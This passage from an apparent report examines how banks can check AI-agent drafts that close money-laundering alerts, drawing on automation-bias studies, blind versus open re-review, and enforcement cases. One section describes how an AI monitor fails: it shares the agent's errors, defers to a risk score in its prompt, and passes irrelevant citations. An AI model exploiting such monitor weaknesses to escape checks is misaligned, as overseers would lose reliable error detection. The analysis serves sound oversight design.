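These were false alarms, whereas a wrong closure is a missed detection, so the result applies more to an agent that escalates too much. It still supports giving sign-off to experienced staff, as does the discharge-note study.

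Experience offered less protection in an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. When it was correct, all three groups gave the correct rating about 80% of the time.

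*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a test at the other end of the range, where the participants' whole task was to find errors that researchers had inserted into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents found 80.0%.

Applied to the careful team's agent, which produces 100 wrong drafts a month, these figures imply very different results:

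| Who was checking | Catch rate | Wrong drafts signed off |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists looking for inserted errors | 89% | 11 |
| Physicians finalising AI-written notes | 83% | 17 |
| Very experienced radiologists given wrong advice | 46% | about 55 |
| Inexperienced radiologists given wrong advice | 20% | 80 |

Some published percentages are not catch rates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a 7% rate of automation bias among pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched from disagreeing with the AI to agreeing with it 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The 7% is 38 divided by all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that the experts resisted 93% of wrong advice.

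### How far these figures carry over to a bank

The true catch rate at a bank could be above or below the figures in the table, but there is good reason to expect it to be below 80%, because errors in these studies were far more common than wrong closures are likely to be. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, so a radiologist saw bad advice several times in a session. *For the record*, a review of speech technology for clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of nearly 90%, but anyone who reads notes with that many errors soon learns to expect them. A bank approver with 833 drafts a month and an agent that is wrong 0.2% of the time would see fewer than two wrong drafts a month.

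Wrong closures are also harder to see than most of the errors in these tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee an AI agent that wrote computer programs. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a check, and sometimes contained a silent defect, one that passed the checks. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran generic tests that could not have revealed the problem. A closure with good reasons, valid citations and the wrong conclusion is a silent defect, and the approver may confirm every citation without discovering what the agent overlooked about the account.

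Bank investigators, on the other hand, know their subject. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, and the three that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias comes from participants who had no reason to try. Investigators have a reason, since their names are on the closures. But an investigator who must sign off 40 drafts a day and gets no credit for catching errors may behave more like the online participants than the experts.

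### When a sample can still expose rubber-stamping

Sampling can expose an approver who reads nothing if the agent makes frequent mistakes and the bank distributes drafts to approvers at random. Random distribution gives everyone roughly the same agent error rate, so a large difference in wrong closures must come from the approvers or from chance. Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time. An approver who catches 80% of the errors has a wrong-closure rate of about 1%, and one who reads nothing has a rate of 5%. If QA re-reviews about 126 files from each in a quarter, the chance of finding four or more wrong closures is 88% for the approver who reads nothing and 4% for the careful one. But even if the other 11 investigators are all careful, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them also reaches four. Four wrong closures are therefore a reason to look more closely at someone's work, but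 not enough to accuse them.

The comparison stops working when the agent is accurate. At an agent error rate of 0.2%, a quarterly sample contains on average 0.25 wrong closures from the approver who reads nothing and 0.05 from the careful one.

False statements that the re-reviewer can check against the records give a larger sample of errors. At the 2% fault rate assumed earlier for citations, about 23 of an approver's 126 sampled files in a quarter would contain at least one. The bank has to keep the agent's original draft so that QA can compare it with the signed version and see what the approver corrected. An approver who corrected none of the 23 probably has a correction rate below 12%. This is the strongest evidence of inattention that an ordinary sample is likely to produce, although a sensible approver may ignore trivial mistakes. If QA counts only the one citation in each draft that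 decides the case, it will have two or three faulty citations per approver in a quarter, which is too few to judge by.

An approver with several confirmed wrong closures and no overrides also deserves attention. Suppose QA finds five. If the approver normally caught half of all wrong drafts, the chance of missing all five would be about 3%. (The bank could measure the catch rate directly by placing alerts with known answers in the queue.)

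The 3% figure depends on the five mistakes being independent. If the agent failed five times to retrieve the same kind of account, the approver may have checked everything in the draft and still missed the problem each time, because the draft didn't show it. For each wrong closure, the re-reviewer should note whether the evidence in the draft was enough to reveal the error.

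## Whether the re-reviewer sees the original decision

The examples so far use open re-review, in which the re-reviewer reads the agent's reasons in the closed file before judging the closure. In blind re-review, someone investigates the alert again without seeing the original decision or the reasons for it.

### Checking the argument instead of the customer

Suppose the garden centre's new signatory joined in the week the deposits began, but the agent never retrieved the list of signatories. The agent's draft compares this April's cash with last April's, cites the statements for both months and proposes closing the alert. The approver accepts it. A month later the re-reviewer checks the two statements, finds the figures correct and passes the closure. The approver and the re-reviewer have both checked the seasonal argument without looking at who controls the account.

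An agent's draft presents only selected evidence. In Torres and colleagues' system, a retrieval program filters records by criteria such as customer number and alert period, ranks the remaining records by relevance, and passes a deliberately compact bundle to the language model. If the garden centre owner's husband has an account under his own customer number, the filter could exclude it. A re-reviewer who works only from the bundle would then miss the account too, and could disagree with the agent only by reading the same records differently.

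Reviewers may not notice that a file is poorly documented. *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation* describes an experiment on auditors who checked colleagues' working papers, the written record behind an audit. When review was electronic instead of face to face, the papers were generally worse. The reviewers did not recognise this or allow for it, and their own judgements suffered.

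### Blind and open second readings in radiology

The largest comparison comes from breast screening, where two people read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) in many European programmes. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed mammograms from 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

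When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% if they could. A disagreement sends the case to a third reader or a panel, so some doubtful recalls skipped that step when the second reader could see the first decision.

When the first reader had cleared a woman, seeing that decision made no measurable difference to the second reader. Among women attending their first screening, second readers would have recalled about 2.3% of those cleared, whether or not they saw the decision. A cleared mammogram is the closest match to a closed alert, so this result counts against blind re-review. However, first readers clear about 95% of women, so second readers already expect a "clear" and learn little from seeing one. They also don't see a page of reasons, as a bank re-reviewer does in an agent's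 draft.

The study was observational, and most centres used only one of the two methods. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, although they had no earlier decision to see. Some of the differences between the methods are therefore probably due to the centres.

A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite supports blind reading more clearly. Blind double reading detected 83% of cancers, against 76% for open double reading, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The Dutch programme had no third reader to settle disagreements.

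*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows how many false alarms an independent second opinion can produce. In 99,013 screenings, the first radiologists recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. Blind second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer, so they recalled between six and seven healthy women for each extra cancer found. A bank should likewise expect many of the closures that a blind re-reviewer disputes to be right.

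In routine peer review in American radiology, the reviewer usually sees the original reading. Under the American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme, a second physician re-reads a random share of examinations. According to *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, the two readings typically differ in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the differences do not matter clinically. The rate could be low because the first readings were good or because the reviewers deferred to them. The article also warns of bias when the reviewer works under the person being reviewed.

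Second readers who can see the first reading still sometimes disagree with it. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review, includes a study of abdominal CT scans in which an open second reading differed from the first in 17% of cases and changed the treatment in 3%.

### Verifying fingerprints and bullets

In a forensic laboratory, a second examiner often verifies the first examiner's conclusion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes what it calls the only empirical study of verification in firearms work, which covered real cases in Europe. The odds that the verifier would disagree were five times higher when the verifier did not know the first conclusion. For example, if verifiers who knew it disagreed in 2% of cases, those who did not would disagree in about 9%. The gap was wider when the first examiner had higher professional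 status than the verifier, which is a reason not to show junior QA staff a senior investigator's decision before they re-review the alert. Nobody knew the true answers in these cases, so the study cannot show that verifiers who did not know the first conclusion were right more often.

Extra reviewers do not always stop a mistake. The FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid bombing investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *A Biased Opinion* suggests that the lack of blind verification may have helped confirm the error. Langenburg's slides, *Bias and Statistics*, cite a collection of 22 cases of mistaken fingerprint identification, nine of which involved three or more examiners.

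Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) found contrary evidence in an experiment on fingerprint verification, *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*. They gave 43 experts the same six pairs of prints. They told 16 that an internationally recognised examiner had reached the conclusions on the worksheet, told 12 that a competent examiner had, and gave the other 15 no conclusions. Seeing the conclusions made experts more cautious about declaring a match. Experts who saw them made four errors, compared with 46 by novices.

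Experts can therefore see a colleague's conclusion without copying it. But caution may be less common among bank re-reviewers than among fingerprint examiners, because a cautious examiner only has to decline to declare a match, while a cautious re-reviewer has to reopen the alert and create work for colleagues.

### Auditors reading each other's memos

Audit review is the closest of these fields to QA on agent drafts, because the reviewer reads someone's written case for a conclusion. In Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, auditors reviewed a memo on whether a client's biggest customer would pay what it owed. Some memos were neutral, while others stressed the evidence for the preparer's conclusion and played down the rest. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted.

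This is reassuring about human preparers who oversell their conclusions, but agent drafts may not look slanted. Torres and colleagues require the model to separate supporting evidence from contradicting and missing evidence. A draft in that format looks balanced even when the agent has failed to find the evidence against closing the alert, so reviewers may trust it more.

A balanced format can also mislead. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno's *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos* (2003) used a case based on a company that had suffered a fraud. Auditors who had to list the important positive and negative evidence on each part of the company's controls rated those controls as more likely to prevent fraud than auditors who wrote other kinds of memo. The form of the memo also affected reviewers' judgements. Agoglia and colleagues' explanation for the higher ratings is that most evidence about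 a company can be favourable even when there is fraud. Similarly, a money launderer's account may show valid identity documents, regular bill payments and one odd wire transfer.

The strongest evidence for open review comes from an experiment by Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman, which Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases* describes. They asked 119 audit managers to review a preparer's judgement on whether a client should reduce the stated value of its inventory. Some managers also learned that the preparer liked or disliked the client's controller. The managers' average recommendations were:

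| Preparer proposed | Managers not told of the preparer's feelings | Managers told of the preparer's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| Reduction of $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 |

Managers who saw only the evidence and the proposal reached fairly similar judgements, and the preparer's judgement did not significantly influence them. Those who also knew the preparer's feelings moved towards the preparer's proposal, even though they had a reason to distrust it. Frank and Hoffman suggest that trying to disregard something keeps it in mind. If so, warning re-reviewers that the agent is too ready to close alerts may not fix the problem.

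All the managers in this experiment received the same evidence about the client, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the preparer leaves something out. That is the more important question for an agent that overlooked the signatories.

### A blind re-review, step by step

A bank could run blind re-reviews as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of closures and mix in some alerts that the team escalated, perhaps one for every four closures. A re-reviewer who receives only closed alerts already knows the original decision.
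2. Remove the decision, the reasons, the agent's evidence bundle and the approver's name. Also hide later notes and SARs that would reveal the outcome. In the English screening centres, the software replaced the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", but a determined second reader could still find it in the paper notes.
3. Have the re-reviewer query the source systems afresh, using only records that existed when the team closed the alert. The agent's choice of records can give away its view, because an agent that suspects nothing may stop searching sooner.
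4. Have the re-reviewer record a decision, the reasons and a list of the records opened, and lock the entry.
5. Show the re-reviewer the original file and compare the decisions and the lists of records.
6. Where the decisions differ, give both sets of reasons to a third person, without names and without saying which came from the agent.
7. Keep these cases out of the data that the bank or vendor uses to tune the agent.

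*Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* used a similar sequence, in which a radiologist reassessed the scans blind and then received the original report. The radiologist scored the report 1 for agreement, 2 for an understandable miss and 3 for something the first reader should have caught. The researchers also looked for the cause of each miss, such as the first reader not seeing an abnormality or seeing it but misinterpreting it. A bank could similarly distinguish records that the agent never retrieved, records in the draft that the approver didn't notice, and records that both misread.

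The third person is necessary because a blind disagreement does not prove that the closure was wrong. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* notes that examiners sometimes change their earlier decisions even when nothing has biased them. Langenburg's slides summarise an experiment in which six experts re-examined eight cases each. They changed six of the 48 decisions, four after misleading context and two without it. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners changed 17% of their judgements when they believed that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. That percentage appears to rest on the same four changes, so it is very rough.

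The seventh step also applies to any store of past cases that the agent can search, such as the one in Torres and colleagues' design. An agent that has seen the re-reviewers' answers will do better on those cases than on new ones, so the bank could no longer use those cases to compare versions of the agent. The bank can still tell the vendor what kind of fault it found and supply other examples.

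### What blind re-review would cost

The illustrative team spends 20 minutes on each open re-review. A blind re-reviewer might need 40 minutes to gather the evidence and decide, plus 5 minutes to compare the result with the original. If 5% of cases also go to a third person for another 40 minutes, that adds an average of 2 minutes per case. (The two readers in the English study disagreed on 3.6% of women when the second was blind.) The total is then 47 minutes per case, or about 59 minutes per sampled closure once the bank adds one escalated alert to the sample for every four closures.

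| | Open | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sampled closure | 20 minutes | about 59 minutes |
| Time for 500 closures | 167 hours | about 490 hours |
| Closures re-reviewed in 167 hours | 500 | about 170 |

At a wrong-closure rate of 0.2%, the 500 closures that can be re-reviewed openly contain one wrong closure on average, and the 170 that can be re-reviewed blind for the same money contain about a third of one. Blind re-review would therefore find more wrong closures only if blind re-reviewers recognised almost three times as large a share of them. If open re-reviewers recognise 27%, the rate for re-screeners in the 2001 Pap test trial, blind ones would have to recognise about 79%. If open re-reviewers recognise more than about 34%, even blind re-reviewers who recognised every wrong closure would find fewer.

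Keeping most of the sample open and adding a small blind one makes more sense. Re-reviewing 50 closures blind each month would take about 49 hours. The year's 600 would contain only one or two wrong closures at this rate, far too few to compare blind and open error rates. Comparing the records that the re-reviewers and the agent looked at would be more useful. If the blind re-reviewers repeatedly checked the accounts of owners' relatives and the agent never did, the bank would have found a fault in the agent, even if every closure in the sample was right.

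Blind re-review can make the estimate of the wrong-closure rate less biased, but it still cannot show whether an approver read the draft.

### When an AI system does the re-review

An AI system could re-review all 10,000 closures and pass only those it disputes to a person. How well this works depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the drafts. In this invented example, 20 closures are wrong and the QA system also disputes 2% of the right ones:

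| | QA system makes different mistakes | QA system shares most mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures it disputes | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right closures it disputes | 200 | 200 |
| Human time at 20 minutes each | 72 hours | 68 hours |

Even the worse system points people to four wrong closures, compared with an average of one in the monthly sample of 500, and takes less than half as much staff time as the sample. An AI re-reviewer could therefore be useful for finding wrong closures, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are. A bank that found four and assumed there were no others would put its error rate at 0.04% when the true rate was 0.2%.

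Language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions, including a leaderboard with 71 models. When two models on that leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one third by chance. The mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

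Buying models from two vendors does not guarantee that their errors are independent. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

The 60% figure does not translate directly to alerts, because a wrongly closed alert has only one wrong answer. A bank needs to know how often the QA model would also close that alert. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring this when they use one model to grade others. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. A QA model from the agent's own vendor would therefore be likely to overrate the agent.

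*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together exactly. The paper gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from other research. Some overlap is unavoidable, since an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Similarly, every reviewer would miss a launderer whose account looks just like a garden centre's.

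An AI re-reviewer may also defer to what it reads. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Who Makes the Decision?* (November 2026), using an agentic system that monitors Bitcoin transactions. One agent gathers evidence, another retrieves regulations, and a language model acting as judge gives a verdict. A further check rejects verdicts that the cited regulations do not support. Separately, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a high risk score.

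Chaughule and colleagues switched the components on and off across 120 cases to see which caused the flags. They gave the fixed rule about 94% of the credit. The judge's own flags all fell on legitimate transactions, and the further check cancelled most of them. The judge's well-cited reasons therefore usually did not explain why a case was flagged.

They then tested the judge alone on 76 sets of evidence, changing only the risk score from 0.10 to 0.90. The results depended on the model, the prompt and the evidence:

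- The system's usual judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, followed the score almost every time. When the score contradicted clear facts, it sided with the score in 96% of calls.
- A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, did so in 16% of calls.
- On real Bitcoin transactions, whose features are anonymous and unreadable, all four models followed the score every time under the system's usual prompt. Chaughule and colleagues point out that this is not irrational when a model cannot interpret the evidence.

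In Torres and colleagues' design, the agent's draft includes a measure of the agent's confidence, which is comparable to the score. A QA model given the draft would get that number along with the arguments for closing the alert. Telling the model to ignore the number may not help, since Chaughule and colleagues cite research in which such instructions failed to remove the influence of a number in the prompt.

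Hiding the score did not make the judge independent, because the agent that gathered the evidence had seen the score, and this affected how it searched. Using features such as the number of wallet look-ups and tool errors, a statistical model could tell high-scoring from low-scoring cases much better than chance (0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For this reason, the blind protocol calls for querying the source systems afresh, whether the re-reviewer is a person or a program. The new arrangement also sent more legitimate transactions to human review, 73% to 100% compared with 50% to 57% before.

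Two of the failures would be easy to miss in a bank. When Chaughule and colleagues replaced the relevant regulations with irrelevant ones, the usual judge still flagged 90% of the violating cases. It often quoted an irrelevant clause as its reason, and the system's citation check accepted the quotation because the clause was real. When the prompt was too long for the model's memory setting, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases. If a bank's QA software counted a missing verdict as agreement, its reported error rate would be very low.

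The study used small open models from 2024 and cases that the researchers wrote with readable facts. It included no human approvers or QA sampling, and newer models may be better at resisting a misleading score. A bank that wants to rely on an AI re-reviewer should therefore test it on its own alerts. People can also re-review a random sample of the closures it passed, preferably blind, to estimate how many were wrong.

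### What open re-review does better

Open re-review takes less work than blind re-review, but it still takes considerable time. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* estimates that re-reading 5% of just five types of scan would take a skilled radiologist over 60 hours a year.

Open re-review also lets the re-reviewer grade the written record, which a blind re-reviewer does not see. Most scorecard items depend on that record, including whether the analyst dealt with the reason for the alert, an item that some of the UBS files failed. The re-reviewer also needs the draft to check its statements against the records, which is one of the better ways to expose an inattentive approver.

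A bank can reduce the risk of deference with little extra work by changing the order of an open re-review. The re-reviewer looks at the alert and the account first, notes which records seem important, and then opens the draft. This is weaker than a blind re-review, but it gives the re-reviewer a list to compare with the agent's evidence.

Open re-review also makes it easier to give staff feedback, because the re-reviewer can point to the sentence or record that went wrong. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes a pilot in which radiologists received the result of every review of their work. If the reviewer recorded a discrepancy, the original radiologist had to look at the images again, and a committee examined the more serious cases. Radiologists still completed only 1,705 of the 2,241 reviews assigned (76%), and one completed only 26%. A bank that assigns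 blind re-reviews at three times the cost should record how many its staff finish.

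## What enforcement cases show about sampling

Firms rarely publish what they find when they re-check their closed alerts, but regulators sometimes describe it when they penalise a firm. Four US cases, against a cryptocurrency exchange, a stockbroker and two banks, give such detail. The orders show which failures were bad enough for a check to find, and which went on for years while auditors approved the programme. They cannot show how often sampling works, because they cover firms whose controls had already broken down.

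### Coinbase and the contractors' closures

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency trading platform with more than 100 million users, has to monitor their transactions much as a bank does. According to its January 2023 *Consent Order* with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times those of January 2020. By the end of 2021, it had a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old.

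Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to clear the backlog. It did not expand its training enough for so many people, and it did not properly track who attended. The contractor firms ran their own quality control, but not always to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing it. The failure then came to light in stages during 2022:

- In March, Coinbase's QA reviews had found serious problems in the work of some contractors.
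- In April, Coinbase told NYDFS that it had resolved the backlog.
- In May, it hired an audit firm to check three contractors, which together had cleared about 73,000 alerts.
- In July, the audit firm reported that more than half of the alerts it had sampled from the three had failed its quality check. Coinbase told NYDFS about the problem and decided to re-review about 11,000 alerts that one of the contractors had cleared.
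- In August, after talking to the independent monitor that NYDFS had required it to hire, Coinbase decided to re-review about 41,000 more alerts from a second contractor.

In a sample of 186 alerts from the contractor with 11,000, 96% had failed, and the failure rate for the contractor with 41,000 was 73%. Each figure covers only one kind of alert, so neither is the contractor's overall rate. The "more than half" figure doesn't describe the whole backlog either, because Coinbase sent the auditors to the contractors whose work already looked bad.

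These failures were so common that almost any sample would have found them. The table applies the formula from the section on sample sizes to Coinbase's rates and to the much lower rates assumed for the illustrative bank:

| Share of closures that fail | Chance that 186 re-reviews find no failure | Re-reviews for a 95% chance of a find |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | practically zero | 1 |
| 73% | practically zero | 3 |
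| 50% | practically zero | 5 |
| 2% | 2% | about 150 |
| 0.2% | 69% | about 1,500 |

When bad closures are as common as they were at Coinbase, QA can even judge individual investigators. If 73% of an investigator's closures were bad, about 31 of the 42 that the illustrative bank re-reviews for that person each month would fail.

NYDFS does not define the quality check, and an alert could presumably fail it for missing evidence or poor notes when closing the alert was right. Even if only one in ten of the failed alerts had been wrongly closed, nearly 10% of the closures in the sample of 186 would have been wrong. NYDFS also found examples of possible money laundering and drug trafficking that Coinbase should have identified sooner. It attributes these delays to the backlog and does not say that contractors had wrongly closed the alerts.

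It is unclear from the order whether the contractors skipped the work or did it badly. The weak training suggests that many did not know how to do it, but a contractor who never opened the account would have left an equally poor file. In either case, the contractors wrote the files themselves, so the re-reviewers could see that something was wrong. If an agent had written thorough drafts and the contractors had approved them without reading them, most of the 186 files would probably have passed.

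Coinbase also took much longer to deal with the problem than to find it. QA noticed it within about three months of the contractors starting, but Coinbase did not decide which alerts to redo until August. The two batches total about 52,000 alerts. At the 20 minutes per re-review assumed earlier, redoing them would take more than 17,000 hours, or almost nine years' work for one person. Coinbase completed its first-level re-review before it signed the order. It also paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

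### Canaccord and the reviews that never happened

Canaccord Genuity is a US stockbroker. Until late 2025 it was also a market maker in shares traded outside the main exchanges, meaning it stood ready to buy or sell them at publicly quoted prices. Many of these shares were low-priced and thinly traded, which makes them easier to manipulate. According to FinCEN's March 2026 consent order, the firm was among the five largest market makers in such low-priced shares between 2018 and 2022.

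Canaccord's software produced reports of trades that showed warning signs, and compliance staff had to review the reports and escalate anything suspicious. Each trade in a report is roughly equivalent to a bank's alert. One report listed possible wash sales, in which the same owner buys and sells a share to create a false impression of activity. Until late 2021, four employees, all with other duties, had more than 100 different reports to review, many of them daily.

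The staff coped partly by improvising filters. The daily report on low-priced shares could run to 50,000 lines, so the employee responsible looked only at executions of more than a million shares that also made up over half of that day's trading in the share. The employee conceded that the purpose was to "manage" the amount of work. The report also sometimes gave the day's market volume as "null" even though the share had traded. FinCEN does not describe how the filter handled those lines, but it may have dropped them because there was no market volume to compare with the execution. Another employee chose the filter for the low-volume report by trial and error in the first couple of weeks in the job, and called the resulting thresholds "arbitrary numbers".

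A QA team that sampled only the trades these employees had looked at would have missed every trade the filters removed. To find those, it would have had to sample from the unfiltered report.

One of Canaccord's written procedures required staff to review only 15% of the trades flagged in the report on "marking the close", which means trading near the end of the day to influence the closing price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stockbrokers, notes in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) that the procedure did not explain how to choose the 15% or why the other 85% should go unreviewed. The report also contained no prices, although the scheme is meant to move a price.

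Canaccord's sampling differed from QA sampling, in which someone was already responsible for reviewing every alert once. Nobody at Canaccord was responsible for reviewing the 85% of alerts outside its 15% sample, and for seven months in 2021 staff did not review the sample either.

### How Canaccord's false records came to light

Some of the reviews were recorded but never done. In late 2020 the self-regulator FINRA began asking for evidence that staff had reviewed particular reports. According to FinCEN, one employee falsified nearly 400 documents, and a second falsified records and backdated some policies.

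FINRA's *Hearing Panel Decision* (2024) covers one compliance employee in detail. It is stronger evidence than a negotiated settlement because the panel heard witnesses and the employee admitted falsifying records. Between 2017 and September 2021 he was responsible for 3,063 reports. He marked 979 of them as reviewed, all on just 60 days. FINRA charged him over 383, which he had marked in batches long after the software produced them. Many of these contained hundreds or thousands of transactions, and he typically spent a few seconds on each report.

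His most serious falsification was meant to support an earlier lie. In September 2021 his supervisors asked about the low-volume reports for 2020, none of which he had reviewed. He told them he had reviewed the reports sporadically. When they asked for documentation, he marked a random selection of the reports as reviewed. The panel suspended him for 12 months and fined him $10,000.

The public record is unlikely to provide a clearer example of rubber-stamping. The 383 false reviews are 39% of all the reports he marked, so a random sample of ten marked reports would have had a 99% chance of including at least one. But the re-reviewer might not have recognised it. Notes were optional, so a false review could look the same as an honest review of a report with nothing suspicious in it, with only a click on a button labelled "Reviewed" to show for either. The re-reviewer would have had to find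 a suspicious trade that the employee had let through, or check how long he had spent on the report. The software had kept time-stamped records that showed this for four of the five types of report.

The sample would also have left out the 2,084 reports that he never marked. Counting the unreviewed reports would have revealed these on any day of the four years.

FinCEN found that Canaccord's compliance officer and head of trading compliance did not confirm that staff were completing the reviews, check the quality of the reviews, or ask why many of the reports had produced no escalations in several years. An outside firm that assessed the programme as of November 2023, two years after Canaccord had dismissed the employee, found that Canaccord still had no quality assurance over investigations.

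The lack of escalations should have been a strong warning. Suppose that a report flagged 10,000 trades over those years and that one in 1,000 deserved a closer look. The chance that an attentive reviewer would find none is about 1 in 22,000. A bank could use the same reasoning on an analyst who never escalates anything, but not on someone who approves an agent's drafts unread, because the agent proposes some escalations and the approver accepts those too.

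Independent testers examined Canaccord every year but missed all of these problems. According to FinCEN, their reports showed a poor understanding of the risks in the business. The testers did not identify the gaps in the design and use of the surveillance reports, and did not adequately test the improvements the firm had made after earlier criticism.

FINRA's own sampling had done better. In a 2016 examination, it reviewed more than 50 flagged transactions and concluded that Canaccord's investigation of them did not appear adequate. Canaccord promised in writing to improve and made some changes, but the SEC found that staff did no genuine review of the low-volume report for the market-making business from June 2019 to March 2022. FINRA's sample was large enough to find the problem, which continued because the firm failed to act on it.

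Canaccord has since reviewed its past trading. The SEC says the firm should have filed about 150 more SARs between February 2019 and March 2022. FinCEN's preliminary count, which covers a longer period, is at least 160. These figures don't give an error rate because neither agency says how many flagged trades the firm re-examined. FinCEN set the penalty at $80 million, which was the record for a stockbroker until August, when Willkie's *FinCEN Sets the Bar Higher, Again* (2026) reported a larger penalty against UBS.

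### CommunityBank of Texas and five minutes an alert

In December 2021 FinCEN fined CommunityBank of Texas $8 million, and the bank admitted major shortcomings in its anti-money-laundering programme. In its order, FinCEN emphasised that the bank had only three analysts, who struggled to review about 100 alerts a day each, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (2021).

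Reviewing 100 alerts in an eight-hour day with no breaks leaves an average of 4.8 minutes for each. Some alerts are easy enough to investigate and write up in that time, such as a repeat of a pattern that the bank investigated last month, but it is hard to believe that all 100 were.

The failures lasted from at least 2015 to 2019. RegReport's *TX bank to pay $8 million in penalties set by FinCEN, OCC* (2021) gives the OCC's estimate that the bank failed to report some $100 million of suspicious activity on time. That sum can't be turned into a wrong-closure rate because it measures money rather than the number of alerts, and because a late report can come from an alert that sat in a queue or one that an analyst wrongly closed.

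During the same five years, "outside examiners" approved the bank's programme. Money Laundering News says the order mentions this only in passing. They could have been government examiners or auditors hired by the bank. They might have read the policies and checked that staff were closing alerts, but not re-investigated any closures. If they did sample closures, they missed problems that FinCEN later considered serious enough for a penalty. The evidence does not show which happened, so this case is a reason not to rely on outside approval, but we can learn little from it about QA sampling.

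An examiner could have learned a good deal from the caseload alone, by dividing a working day by 100, without re-reviewing any files. A bank that uses agents loses some of this evidence, because agents are meant to speed up the work. If approving a draft takes two minutes, roughly what Amalgamated's forecast implies, 100 drafts take only three hours and 20 minutes, and the caseload that looked impossible in Texas would look light. An examiner would need some other basis for deciding whether two minutes was enough, such as how many records a careful approver has to open.

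### Community Federal and the alerts a system closed

The case closest to agent closures concerns Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. According to the OCC's *Consent Order*, the bank's payment processing business, including cross-border payments, had grown quickly since 2020. The bank used an automated system to decide which alerts staff should review and to close the rest. Faults in the system's logic, data and methodology led it to close alerts that staff should have reviewed. The OCC found that, as a result, the system closed "a very high percentage" of all the alerts it received.

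The OCC does not state the percentage, give an error rate, or say whether the system used AI. The bank neither admits nor denies the findings.

A high rate of automatic closure does not by itself show a fault. If 95% of a bank's alerts are false positives, as software vendors claim, a perfect triage system would close 95% of them. To know whether this system was closing too many, someone had to investigate some of the alerts it had closed. A small sample might have been enough. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 alerts deserved review and the system forwarded only 200. Even if all 200 were among the 500, it had wrongly closed the other 300, about 3% of its 9,800 closures. A random sample of 100 closures would then have had a 96% chance of including at least one wrong one.

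The OCC does not say whether the bank took such a sample, but it says the bank's internal auditor failed to identify weaknesses in the programme, left high-risk areas out of the audit's scope and did not test them effectively. A larger sample from the areas the auditor did examine would not have helped, since the errors were presumably elsewhere. The order's section on suspicious activity requires the bank to have effective monitoring systems and handle alerts effectively, but it does not mention QA samples. The bank must also hire an outside consultant to look for past suspicious activity it failed to report, and the OCC will review the consultant's method before the work starts.

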